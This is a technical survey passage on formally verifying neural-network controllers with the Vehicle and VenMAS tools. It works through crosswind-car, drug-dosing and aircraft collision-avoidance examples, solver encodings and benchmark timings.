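An alternative is to build all of this inside a prover, as several projects have done with general SMT solvers. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. The machine-learning library PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in provers supported three. Daggitt and colleagues also know of no prover that connects to training libraries, and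 work done inside one prover would not carry over to the others.

### A car in a crosswind

The main example adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. The documentation of Imandra, an industrial theorem prover, reproduces the original, in which positions and wind speeds are whole numbers. The proof lists 13 "good" combinations of position and sideways drift and shows that the car always moves from one to another. Daggitt and colleagues add a noisy sensor and replace the hand-written controller with a three-layer network.

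The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At time t, let pₜ be its distance from the centre line, vₜ its own sideways velocity, wₜ the wind speed and rₜ the sensor's reading of the position. In each time step the wind changes by dₜ and the sensor makes an error nₜ. The controller c receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in velocity:

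wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + dₜ₊₁
pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ + wₜ₊₁
rₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + nₜ₊₁
vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + c(rₜ₊₁, rₜ)

In the Vehicle tutorial *Exporting to Agda*, the wind speed shifts by at most 1 metre per second and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The theorem is that |pₜ| ≤ 3 at every step for every sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors within these limits, without assigning probabilities to them.

The proof needs one condition on the controller, which is Φ in this example. For all readings x (current) and y (previous) between −3.25 and 3.25,

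|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The expression 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is where the car would be next if it repeated its last movement. The controller's correction must bring this predicted position to within 1.25 metres of the centre.

Daggitt and colleagues prove the theorem in Agda, an interactive prover, by induction over the sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors. The update rules show how the induction step works. The car's last movement was pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = vₜ₋₁ + wₜ. Its next movement is the same, plus the controller's correction and the new wind shift, so

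pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + c(rₜ, rₜ₋₁) + dₜ₊₁.

Each position is the reading minus the sensor error. Substituting this gives

pₜ₊₁ = [c(rₜ, rₜ₋₁) + 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁] − 2nₜ + nₜ₋₁ + dₜ₊₁.

The two earlier positions were within 3 metres of the centre, so their readings are within 3.25 and the condition on the controller applies. This condition keeps the bracket below 1.25 in absolute value. The sensor errors add at most 0.5 + 0.25 and the wind shift adds at most 1, so the total is below 3 and the car is still on the road. A car that starts at rest in the centre, with no wind, moves at most 1 metre in the first step, so the induction can begin.

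These constants leave no margin in the proof. If the sensor error could reach 0.3 metres, the same sum would be 3.15, and the proof would need a stricter condition on the controller.

The proof is by induction, so it covers runs of any length. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues contrast this with automated tools that compute a system's reachable states step by step and rarely go beyond a few hundred steps.

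The model limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it becomes, and it lets the car adjust its sideways velocity without limit. The controller does not need to be a neural network, because the formula c(x, y) = y − 2x makes the controlled expression exactly zero. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario, small enough to fit in the paper. It shows that the parts of the proof fit together but gives little indication of how hard a realistic controller would be to verify.

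### From metres to solver queries

The embedding function maps positions between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The unembedding function leaves the output y unchanged. If x₀ and x₁ are the network's two inputs, the current reading is 8x₀ − 4 and the previous one is 8x₁ − 4. The limits on the readings become

(−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625.

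The expression in the controller condition becomes

y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y − 4.

It must lie between −1.25 and 1.25, so the network must satisfy 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25. A counterexample violates one side or the other, which gives two queries. Both require x₀ and x₁ to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. In addition,

- the low query requires 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75;
- the high query requires 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

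Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues print these two queries, with the signs reversed in the high one. If Marabou finds no solution to either, the controller condition holds for all permitted readings.

Suppose instead that the network outputs −1 when x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.5. Then 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y = 12 − 4 − 1 = 7, which solves the high query. Vehicle converts the solution back into the problem space, where the current reading is 2 metres and the previous one was 0. If the car repeated its last movement, it would be at 4 metres, and a correction of −1 only brings that to 3. An engineer can understand this failure without knowing how the program normalises its data.

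### How the compiler eliminates variables

In the car example, each reading corresponds to one network input, so the substitution is easy. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes the general procedure. The standard query format for network verifiers allows variables only for network inputs and outputs, so the compiler has to remove every other variable the engineer used.

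In one of their examples, the task is to find positive numbers a and b such that f(a + b, a − b) > 0. The network's inputs are x₀ = a + b and x₁ = a − b. Solving these equations gives a = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and b = (x₀ − x₁)/2, so the query can drop a and b and instead require both expressions, and the network's output, to be positive. The 2025 version of the compiler solves such equations by Gaussian elimination. Where a variable has only upper and lower bounds, it uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which requires every lower bound to be no greater than every upper bound. For instance, some z with x₀ ≤ z ≤ x₁ exists exactly when x₀ ≤ x₁.

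Gaussian elimination is slow on large inputs because, in the worst case, its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The newer algorithm therefore treats an image as a single variable for as long as it can. If the specification contains an equation for the whole image, the compiler substitutes it in one step. It splits the image into rows and pixels only when no such equation exists.

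Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey measured compilation time for robustness and for monotonicity, the property that an output never falls when an input rises. The time grew linearly with the number of inputs, which they varied from 100 to 6,000. When they forced the compiler to work pixel by pixel, compiling the robustness specification quickly became impractical. The compiler also turned the ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. These times do not include the solver's work, which is the harder part for most networks.

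The compiler can reduce that work by removing duplicate networks. A specification that requires f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1 applies f twice, so a direct translation would give the solver two copies of every neuron. The compiler merges the copies when it can prove that their inputs are equal.

A specification may need several queries. Vehicle arranges them in a tree, with the queries at the leaves and an "and" or "or" at each branching point. For example, if an engineer requires one condition on braking and another on steering, an "and" joins the two parts of the tree, and Vehicle reports success only if both conditions hold.

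### Specifications that Vehicle rejects

Daggitt and colleagues stress that Vehicle makes queries to its solver, Marabou, easier to write and read but does not extend what Marabou can verify. The 2025 version of Vehicle rejects two kinds of specification.

A non-linear specification multiplies or divides variables by each other. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of one car following another. The rear car can avoid a collision if the gap between them exceeds v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B the braking rate. This condition is non-linear because v is squared. The newer compiler can translate some non-linear constraints, but few solvers accept them. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues report that existing non-linear solvers do not yet support the query format that Vehicle needs.

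Alternating quantifiers are the other obstacle, because Marabou cannot express them in a query. It checks a claim about all inputs by searching for a single counterexample. Suppose the claim is that for every position there is some speed at which the controller brakes. A counterexample would be a position at which the controller brakes at no speed, and confirming that requires a proof about all speeds inside the search for a position.

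Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so an error message has to show where the problem lies. Vehicle checks the specification again with special typing rules that track which expressions are linear and which quantifiers they contain, then uses the result to explain the problem to the user.

### Exporting the result to Agda

Once Marabou has settled the queries, Vehicle writes an Agda file containing the controller condition. The file declares the controller as a function from two numbers to one but does not define it, because the network would be too large for Agda. The proof about the car then uses the condition like any other lemma.

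Agda delegates checking that lemma to Vehicle through a macro in the file, and Vehicle looks up the result in a "proof cache". The cache holds the query tree, the answer to each query, and the location and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) of every network file. If someone retrains the network, its hash changes and the check fails. Looking up a hash is quick, and an Agda user needs that speed because they may recheck a proof several times a minute and cannot wait for Marabou each time.

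This protection has gaps. According to the Vehicle manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the file or when the file's contents change. Agda can therefore miss a change to the network during a single session. If the user exports a specification without a cache, Vehicle turns every property into an unproved assumption, and Agda accepts the proof about the car even if the network doesn't satisfy the condition.

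The export to Agda also has to separate two kinds of statement that look the same in Vehicle. Agda can calculate whether one given number is smaller than another, but not whether a condition holds for every output of a network it has no definition for. The export therefore has to write the second kind as a proposition that needs a proof. Vehicle works out which kind each statement is, so engineers who know machine learning but not theorem proving can ignore the distinction.

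### Training from the same specification

Networks often fail to learn a property such as the controller condition from data alone. Vehicle therefore also compiles the specification into a loss function, whose value training is meant to reduce. This translation, called a differentiable logic, replaces true and false with a measure of how badly the network violates the property.

DL2, one of the logics that Vehicle offers, penalises a violated inequality by the amount of the violation. In the failing case above, the controlled expression was 3 and should have been below 1.25, so the penalty is 1.75. An output of −3 instead of −1 would reduce the expression to 1 and the penalty to 0. Training draws sample readings from the permitted range, computes the penalties and adjusts the network's weights to reduce them.

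Other logics combine requirements differently. The talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) gives one in which 0 means true and 1 means false. If two statements have the values a and b, "both hold" has the value a + b − ab and "at least one holds" has the value ab. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, these are 0.6 and 0.1. The formulas are smooth, which helps training, but they break some ordinary laws of logic. For example, stating a requirement of value 0.5 twice raises its value to 0.75, although its meaning is unchanged.

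No logic yet meets all the needs of both training and proof. Komendantskaya writes that, among several well-known fuzzy logics, only Gödel logic has a sound and complete extension to statements about "all" or "some" inputs, and she considers its connectives unsuitable for gradient-based training. Whichever logic an engineer picks, a loss of zero on the samples does not prove the property for the readings in between, so the network still has to pass Marabou's check.

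### What the proof takes for granted

Even when all three lemmas are proved, the result depends on several assumptions. For example, Vehicle treats the network's values as real numbers, but deployed networks use between 4 and 32 bits per number. Daggitt and colleagues describe this mismatch as an open problem.

Vehicle also needs a specification that someone can write down, and the researchers say this is why it is not easy to apply to computer vision or natural language. One specification can include several networks, so an engineer could declare a stop-sign detector and use it as NESAL does, but the detector's mistakes would pose the same risk.

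The compiler could also introduce errors. Daggitt and colleagues report Agda proofs that the translations into solver queries and loss functions are sound, but no such proof for the translation into prover code. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues later gave a written argument that the main step of that translation is sound, assuming the type-checker works correctly. For the newer query compiler, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey argue that each step is sound but leave a fully formal proof to future work.

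The largest assumption is that Marabou's results are correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but when the solver reports that no solution exists, there is no input to run. Komendantskaya notes that even complete verifiers suffer from programming errors and numerical imprecision, which an attacker could exploit. Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, since a mature one is a large and complicated program.

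### Proof certificates

A proof certificate is a record of the solver's reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Such a record always exists for linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The checker only has to do the multiplication and addition.

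A ReLU network also needs a list of cases. Take a single neuron y = max(0, x) with x ≤ 1, and the claim that y is always below 1.5. The solver looks for a counterexample with y ≥ 1.5 and reports that there is none. Its certificate covers two cases:

- If the neuron is active, y ≤ x. Adding x ≤ 1 and 1.5 ≤ y gives 1.5 ≤ 1, a contradiction.
- If the neuron is inactive, y ≤ 0. Adding 1.5 ≤ y gives 1.5 ≤ 0, a contradiction.

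For a larger network, the cases form a tree that follows the solver's search, with a set of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the branches cover every possibility and that each one ends in a contradiction. The tree can be very large, because certificates do not reduce the number of cases the solver had to consider.

According to Komendantskaya, Isac and colleagues extended the Marabou solver to produce such certificates and wrote a checker for them in C++. That checker was unverified and used floating-point arithmetic, so Desmartin and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, which supports exact arithmetic and can prove properties of the programs it runs. Komendantskaya calls their checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

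Vehicle does not use these certificates yet, and Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues list the connection as future work in their 2026 paper. A user of any of the provers therefore has to trust both Vehicle and the solver. A certificate for Marabou's answer would still leave the compiler unchecked, because it would show that a query has no solution but not that the query expresses the original specification.

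Komendantskaya calls the larger goal of this work "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code". In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof of its properties, often in the same language, so that the two stay consistent. She extends the idea to programs of the form s(u ∘ f ∘ e), whose proof consists of the three lemmas. Vehicle achieves part of this goal. She argues that the goal also requires more solvers, and provers with better support for probability and differential equations.

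### More provers and a drug-dosing device

The 2025 version exported only to Agda, which has weak libraries for this kind of work. Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions there. This is sound only if the network contains no functions such as tanh, whose values are generally not fractions. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues added support for Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car theorem in all four provers. Each prover needed fewer than 1,000 lines in the compiler, compared with about 60,000 lines of Haskell for the connections to training and verification tools. Only the Agda and Rocq versions can use the proof cache. With the other two, the user must check that the exported file still matches the network.

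Rocq's libraries made it possible to verify a system that changes continuously, in which a simulated medical device gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

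After a single dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt)),

where V is the blood volume, and kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The device waits at least until one dose has peaked before it gives the next, so the contribution of earlier doses can only decline from then on. It is therefore enough that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose stays within the limit.

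The time of the peak depends only on kₐ and kₑ, so once those are fixed, the exponentials in this condition are constants and the condition is linear in the concentration and the dose. If time were a variable, the exponentials would make the condition unsuitable for Marabou. The specification uses fractions slightly above and below the exact constants, and Rocq proves that these bounds are correct. Only the Rocq proof, which is about 1,200 lines long, involves derivatives and logarithms. Marabou verified the linear condition for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

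The properties that Vehicle exported to Rocq do not quite match this condition. Because Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues had to adapt the specification. The exported properties require every dose to be greater than zero and, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, below 0.001. If the concentration is exactly at the limit of 30, any such dose pushes it over, by up to about 0.00004. This excess is medically irrelevant, but the theorem allows none. The researchers state that the properties in their original specification are sufficient for the theorem.

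The safety condition also sets no useful minimum dose, so a network that gave every patient almost nothing could satisfy it. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues trained their network to show that the specification is satisfiable, and they do not report testing whether its doses would treat an infection.

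## Agents with neural perception and programmed control (VenMAS)

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presents VenMAS, a tool that fully automates the verification of systems in which several agents have different aims, but only for a fixed number of steps. The proof about Vehicle's car covers runs of any length, but a person had to find the induction behind it, and only the car made deliberate choices. VenMAS takes a model of the agents and a property such as "this aircraft can be clear of the other one three seconds from now", translates both into mixed-integer linear programs, and passes these to the solver Gurobi. The researchers knew of no other tool that could check such properties for agents with neural components.

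### Neural interpreted systems

Akintunde and colleagues call their model a neural interpreted system. It extends interpreted systems, a standard way to model several agents that each know only their own state. An agent has a finite set of actions and the following parts:

- The private state holds what the agent knows without perceiving anything, such as an aircraft's climb rate.
- The percept holds the latest output of the agent's neural network. The private state and the percept together form the local state.
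- The observation function computes the percept from the agent's local state and the state of the environment. It is a piecewise linear network, or a piecewise linear combination of several.
- The protocol lists the actions that the agent may take in each local state.
- The transition function computes the next private state from the current local state and everyone's actions.

The environment has its own states, actions, protocol and transition function, but no percept. The networks are used only for perception, and programmed rules determine the agent's actions. An autonomous vehicle has this structure if a network interprets the camera images and ordinary code computes the steering angle.

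Every function in the model has to be piecewise linear. Akintunde and colleagues point out that piecewise linear functions can approximate non-linear physics to any precision, but a proof then applies only to the approximation. A percept can be any list of numbers, so the rules could use a classifier's logits, but not its exact softmax probabilities, because softmax is not piecewise linear.

The number of agents is fixed, and an agent remembers only what its local state contains. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) lifts the first restriction, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) lifts the second.

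### One cycle: act, update, observe

In each step, every agent picks an action that its protocol permits, and all agents act at once. The transition functions then update the private states and the environment. The networks compute new percepts from the updated state, and these percepts determine which actions are permitted in the next step.

The paper's main example has two aircraft, the "ownship" and the "intruder". Each has a neural collision-avoidance system that gives its pilot an advisory every second. The climb rate is the private state, the latest advisory is the percept, and the pilot's acceleration is the action. Suppose the intruder is 90 feet above the ownship and climbs at 5 feet per second, while the ownship descends at 5 feet per second. The ownship's latest advisory is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. One cycle could then run as follows:

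- Act: the ownship is descending too slowly, so its pilot has to accelerate downwards and picks 9.33 feet per second squared. The intruder's pilot keeps a steady climb rate.
- Update: over one second, the gap grows by 5 + 5 + ½ × 9.33 ≈ 14.67 feet, to 104.67 feet. The ownship now descends at 14.33 feet per second.
- Observe: the networks take in the new gap, both climb rates and the time left until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. They score nine possible advisories for each aircraft, and the one with the highest score becomes that aircraft's new percept.

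If the protocol permits several accelerations, the pilot's choice among them is nondeterministic.

### A logic for what agents can bring about

VenMAS properties are written in bATL*, a bounded version of alternating-time temporal logic. A formula φ takes one of these forms:

φ ::= p | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟪Γ⟫Xᵏφ | ⟦Γ⟧Xᵏφ

Here p is a basic statement about the current state, such as "safe", Γ is a group of agents that may include the environment, and k is a number of steps. The aircraft study uses one formula of each of the last two kinds. With k = 3, they read:

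- ⟪own⟫X³ safe: the ownship can act so that the aircraft are safe after three steps, whatever the intruder does.
- ⟦int⟧X³ safe: whatever the intruder does, the ownship can respond so that the aircraft are safe after three steps. In other words, the intruder cannot prevent it.

The two formulas, which can be called the ownship property and the intruder property, differ in who chooses first. Suppose each pilot must go up or down, and they are safe only if they go in opposite directions. Neither choice by the ownship is safe against both choices by the intruder, so the ownship property fails for one step. But the ownship has a safe response to each choice by the intruder, so the intruder property holds. The ownship property implies the intruder property, but not the other way round.

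Akintunde and colleagues paraphrase ⟦Γ⟧Xᵏφ to mean that φ "will hold" whatever Γ does. Their formal definition is weaker and requires only that the other agents and the environment can respond in a way that makes φ true. The paraphrase is accurate when Γ contains everyone, because then nobody is left to respond.

Both formulas describe only the state after exactly k steps. Aircraft that come too close after two steps and separate again after three still satisfy "safe after three steps". Ruling this out requires a longer formula, such as the bounded "until", ⟪Γ⟫(φ Uᵏ ψ). This formula means that the group Γ can bring about ψ within k steps and keep φ true until then.

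The logic used by VenMAS also does not require an agent's strategy to prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) calls this requirement, known as uniformity, essential for agents with imperfect information. Suppose that a pilot should climb if the other aircraft is slightly below and descend if it is slightly above. The pilot's local state contains only a climb rate and an advisory, which might be identical in the two cases. VenMAS can still report that the pilot has a strategy, because a good action exists in each case. A proof of the ownship property therefore does not show that a pilot with only this information could carry out the strategy.

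### Why the properties have a step limit

Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simpler model with one agent by showing that such a system can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

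The simulation stores the tape as digits of real numbers. One number holds the symbols to the left of the machine's head and another holds those to the right. In each, the digit nearest the head comes first. Suppose the left part is 0.21, the right part is 0.12, and the machine has to write a 2 and move right. The new left part is (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221. The head now reads 1, the first digit of the old right part, and the new right part is 10 × 0.12 − 1 = 0.2.

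Everything here is linear except reading the first digit, which a continuous function can do because the tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. Ten times a stored number never falls between 1.3 and 2, for example, so the function can change its value inside that gap. If x is ten times the stored number, the two-ReLU function max(0, 1 − max(0, 3x − 4)) is 1 for x up to 4/3 and 0 for x from 5/3 upwards, so it detects whether the first digit is a 2.

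The system reaches a certain state exactly when the Turing machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. The proof needs no nondeterminism, and its agent always performs the same action. No automatic tool can therefore give a correct answer for every system in the class, although proofs about particular systems are still possible, such as the induction for Vehicle's car.

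Limiting the question to k steps makes it decidable, because k steps of a piecewise linear system can be written as a finite set of constraints. Akintunde and colleagues also argue that the limit is reasonable in practice, because errors in other software have often appeared within a few steps of the start.

### From a formula to a mixed-integer program

Like NESAL's verifier, VenMAS searches for a counterexample, here an initial state in which the property is false. Negating the ownship property swaps "some" and "every", so VenMAS looks for a state where, for every action of the ownship, some action of the intruder leaves the aircraft unsafe. Because "safe" means a vertical gap of more than 100 feet, "unsafe" means a gap of at most 100 feet, which avoids the strict inequalities that MILP solvers do not support.

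The programmed rules become linear constraints that binary variables switch on and off. Take a pilot who has to accelerate until the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second. If v is the climb rate, a the acceleration and c a binary variable, the rule is

c = 1 ⇒ v ≥ 25 and a = 0
c = 0 ⇒ v ≤ 25 and a = 9.33

These are indicator constraints. The climb rate update, v′ = v + a, is already linear. The networks add their ReLU constraints, and further binary variables select the network to run and the advisory with the highest score. For each combination of actions, these constraints together determine the next state y from the current state x.

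VenMAS then encodes the choices between actions:

- For "some action", it creates one binary variable per action and requires these variables to add up to 1. The variable that equals 1 switches on the constraints for its action.
- For "every action", it creates a separate copy of the next state for each action and requires the rest of the formula to hold in all copies.

To check a property over k steps, VenMAS applies these rules k times. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the resulting program has a solution exactly when a counterexample exists, so the method is sound and complete for its class. This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, as it does for other MILP verifiers, but VenMAS runs Gurobi with its default tolerance of one millionth.

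### One step by hand

A toy version of the aircraft problem illustrates both rules. Let x be the vertical gap, with the intruder above the ownship. Each aircraft can hold its altitude or descend. The gap grows by 10 feet if the ownship descends and shrinks by 5 feet if the intruder does. The gap starts between 90 and 94 feet, and the aircraft are safe if it exceeds 100 feet after one step.

To refute the ownship property, the solver has to find a gap x at which the intruder has a harmful response to both of the ownship's actions. Let y be the next gap if the ownship descends, and z the next gap if it holds. The constraints, with binary variables p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂, are

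90 ≤ x ≤ 94
p₁ + p₂ = 1,  p₁ = 1 ⇒ y = x + 10,  p₂ = 1 ⇒ y = x + 5,  y ≤ 100
q₁ + q₂ = 1,  q₁ = 1 ⇒ z = x,  q₂ = 1 ⇒ z = x − 5,  z ≤ 100

One solution is x = 92 with p₂ = 1 and q₁ = 1, which gives y = 97 and z = 92. If the ownship descends, the intruder descends too, and if the ownship holds, the gap is still too small, so the property is false. If the initial gap were between 96 and 99 feet, y would be at least 101 however the intruder responded. The constraints would then have no solution, which would prove the property.

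To refute the intruder property, the intruder has to commit to one action that works against both of the ownship's responses. There is then a single choice, with binary variables r₁ and r₂:

r₁ + r₂ = 1,  y ≤ 100,  z ≤ 100
r₁ = 1 ⇒ y = x + 10 and z = x
r₂ = 1 ⇒ y = x + 5 and z = x − 5

With the original initial gap, r₂ = 1 solves this as well, so the intruder can keep the aircraft too close by descending.

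The toy example leaves out perception, which would make no difference over a single step. In a second step, each pilot's options would depend on the new advisories, so the program would have to include the networks for each copy of the state.

### One large program or many small ones

The encoding described so far, which Akintunde and colleagues call monolithic, produces one program. Their alternative, the compositional encoding, fixes the choices in advance and produces a separate program for each combination. In the toy example, the two variables p and the two variables q allow 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, so the ownship property requires four small programs. One of them contains only y = x + 5, z = x and the limits on x, y and z. The intruder property requires two programs. A property is false if any of its programs has a solution, and true otherwise. In the full system, the small programs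 still need binary variables for the ReLUs, but not for the agents' choices.

The small programs are independent, so several processors can work on them at once, and the tool can stop as soon as one has a solution.

Both encodings grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the agent has two actions, encoding "every action" in the monolithic program takes two copies of the state after one step. Each copy has two successors, so there are four copies after two steps, eight after three and 32 after five, for a total of 62 over the five steps.

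The number of small programs grows much faster. Refuting the ownship property requires, for each of the two state copies, one of two responses by the intruder and a way to refute the property over the remaining steps. If N programs cover the remaining steps, each copy has 2N possibilities and the two together have (2N)². The numbers for one to four steps are therefore 4, 64, 16,384 and more than a billion. For the intruder property, the intruder's choice applies to both copies, so the formula is 2N², which gives 2, 8, 128 and 32,768.

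Some properties avoid this growth in the monolithic program, such as "whatever everyone does, the aircraft are safe after k steps". This property is false if even one sequence of actions ends in an unsafe state, so the program needs only one new state per step and grows linearly with k. Each step still needs constraints for every combination of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

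### How hard the problem is

Akintunde and colleagues show that the verification problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. Computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying a single ReLU network.

The proof carries over from the single-agent model and uses formulas such as "for every p there is some q such that p and q differ", where p and q are true or false. Each step of the simulated system assigns a value to one variable. The property keeps the formula's "every" and "some", and the network computes at the end whether the values make the formula true. The difficulty therefore comes from alternating "every" and "some" as well as from the ReLUs.

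The problem also lies in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems for which an exponentially long computation can confirm a "no" answer given the right evidence. Here the evidence is values for the binary variables in the monolithic program, which may be exponentially large. Fixing those values leaves an ordinary linear program. Akintunde and colleagues leave open whether the problem is PSPACE-complete, which would make the upper and lower bounds match. It would be PSPACE-complete if every false property had a counterexample whose initial state has a short description.

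The 2021 paper proves that verifying a single agent against a property of the form "every state within k steps is safe" is coNP-complete. Verifying that one ReLU network never produces a forbidden output is also coNP-complete.

### One agent on slippery ice and in the air

VenMAS grew out of work on single agents. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) verified a network acting in an environment modelled as deterministic. The 2021 paper adds nondeterminism, but its agent consists only of networks that choose the actions, without a separate programmed controller. It states properties in a bounded version of computation tree logic, which can express that something holds on some path or on all paths but cannot refer to the abilities of particular agents. Imperial College London's *Software* page lists this single-agent version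 as VenMAS-ND and the multi-agent version as VenMAS-MA. It also lists separate tools for verifying swarms with probabilistic behaviour.

The first experiment with the single-agent version used a grid of nine icy tiles, two with holes. The agent tries to walk from one corner to the opposite one, but it may slip and move to the left or right of its chosen direction. Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to reach the goal. They proved that the agent never falls into a hole within ten steps, however it slips. They also showed that, for every k up to 10, the agent is not guaranteed to avoid the holes and be at the goal after exactly k steps.

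One unlucky series of slips is enough to make the second property false, even if the agent usually arrives.

The small programs were much faster here. They took about 10 seconds to prove safety over eight steps, while the single program took 3,476 seconds and then exceeded the one-hour limit at nine steps. Akintunde and colleagues attribute the difference to the single program's looser bounds. If the agent is on the middle tile and tries to move down, it may land on any of three tiles. Each small program covers one of these cases, so the next position is known exactly. The single program needs bounds wide enough for all three, and these become looser as they pass through the network in later steps.

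The other experiment had one aircraft with a collision-avoidance system and an intruder in level flight. The pilot could choose among three accelerations for each advisory, and the property was that the vertical gap exceeds 100 feet after k steps, whatever the pilot chooses. One counterexample began with the intruder 129 feet below and the ownship descending at 22.5 feet per second. The system advised climbing, and the pilot accelerated upwards at 8.05 feet per second squared. After three seconds the ownship had fallen by

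22.5 × 3 − ½ × 8.05 × 3² ≈ 31.3 feet,

which left a gap of 97.7 feet. The advisory was sensible, but the aircraft could not stop its descent in time.

In this experiment, the single program was usually faster. For seven of the twelve initial descent rates, it finished the ten-step check in less than three seconds, while the small programs took about 170 to 180 seconds. Three choices per step give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, and Akintunde and colleagues explain that the bounds stayed tight enough for the solver to handle them all together. The five steepest descents were harder for both encodings. The single program took between 68 seconds and more than an hour on them, probably because these cases are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the bounds are looser.

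### Two aircraft, each with its own pilot

The multi-agent study gives both aircraft a collision-avoidance system, so the intruder can now climb and descend as well. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced this system, VerticalCAS, as an open-source imitation of a real one for large aircraft. Researchers still use it as a test case, for example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Its nine advisories range from "clear of conflict" to an urgent climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. The 2021 VenMAS paper gives these rates in feet per second, apparently a mistake, since 2,500 feet per second is faster than sound.

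VerticalCAS uses one network for each possible previous advisory, so each aircraft has nine. In the VenMAS study, each network has four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 neurons and nine outputs. If the single program contains one such network per aircraft for each of the 62 state copies, it has about 39,000 ReLUs for five steps.

Julian and Kochenderfer used a probabilistic model to derive the scores that the networks learn. In that model, a pilot chooses the average acceleration half the time and each extreme a quarter of the time. VenMAS drops these probabilities and gives each pilot two possible accelerations per step, without weighting either one. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) later included probabilities in a model of the same two aircraft.

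Akintunde and colleagues tested the ownship property and the intruder property for one to five steps, with a limit of one hour per test. The ownship is initially descending at 5 feet per second and the intruder is climbing at the same rate, with 25 seconds until they lose horizontal separation. The intruder begins at −30, 10, 50 or 90 feet relative to the ownship, give or take 2 feet. The table shows the running times in seconds.

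| Property | Initial height (feet) | Small programs in parallel, 3 steps | Small programs in sequence, 3 steps | Single program, 3 steps | Single program, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownship | −30 | 104 | 59 | 303 | over an hour |
| Ownship | 10 | over an hour | over an hour | 994 | over an hour |
| Ownship | 50 | over an hour | over an hour | 0.7 | 9.6 |
| Ownship | 90 | over an hour | over an hour | 0.9 | 9.2 |
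| Intruder | −30 | 55 | 22 | 907 | over an hour |
| Intruder | 10 | 565 | 1,824 | 934 | over an hour |
| Intruder | 50 | 69 | 214 | 0.7 | 9.5 |
| Intruder | 90 | 101 | 310 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

The small programs did not finish four steps for any initial height. The single program also did not finish four steps for initial heights of −30 and 10 feet, but at 50 and 90 feet it finished all five steps in less than ten seconds.

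Akintunde and colleagues believe the single program did well at 50 and 90 feet because a solver can rule out a solution to one program with tight bounds faster than it can check several programs. They found the small programs more efficient at −30 and 10 feet, and suggest that this is because the search can end once one of them is found to have a solution. This explanation does not fit every result, since only the single program finished three steps for the ownship property at 10 feet. They conclude that it is unclear which encoding is better in general, because the difficulty of a MILP is hard to predict.

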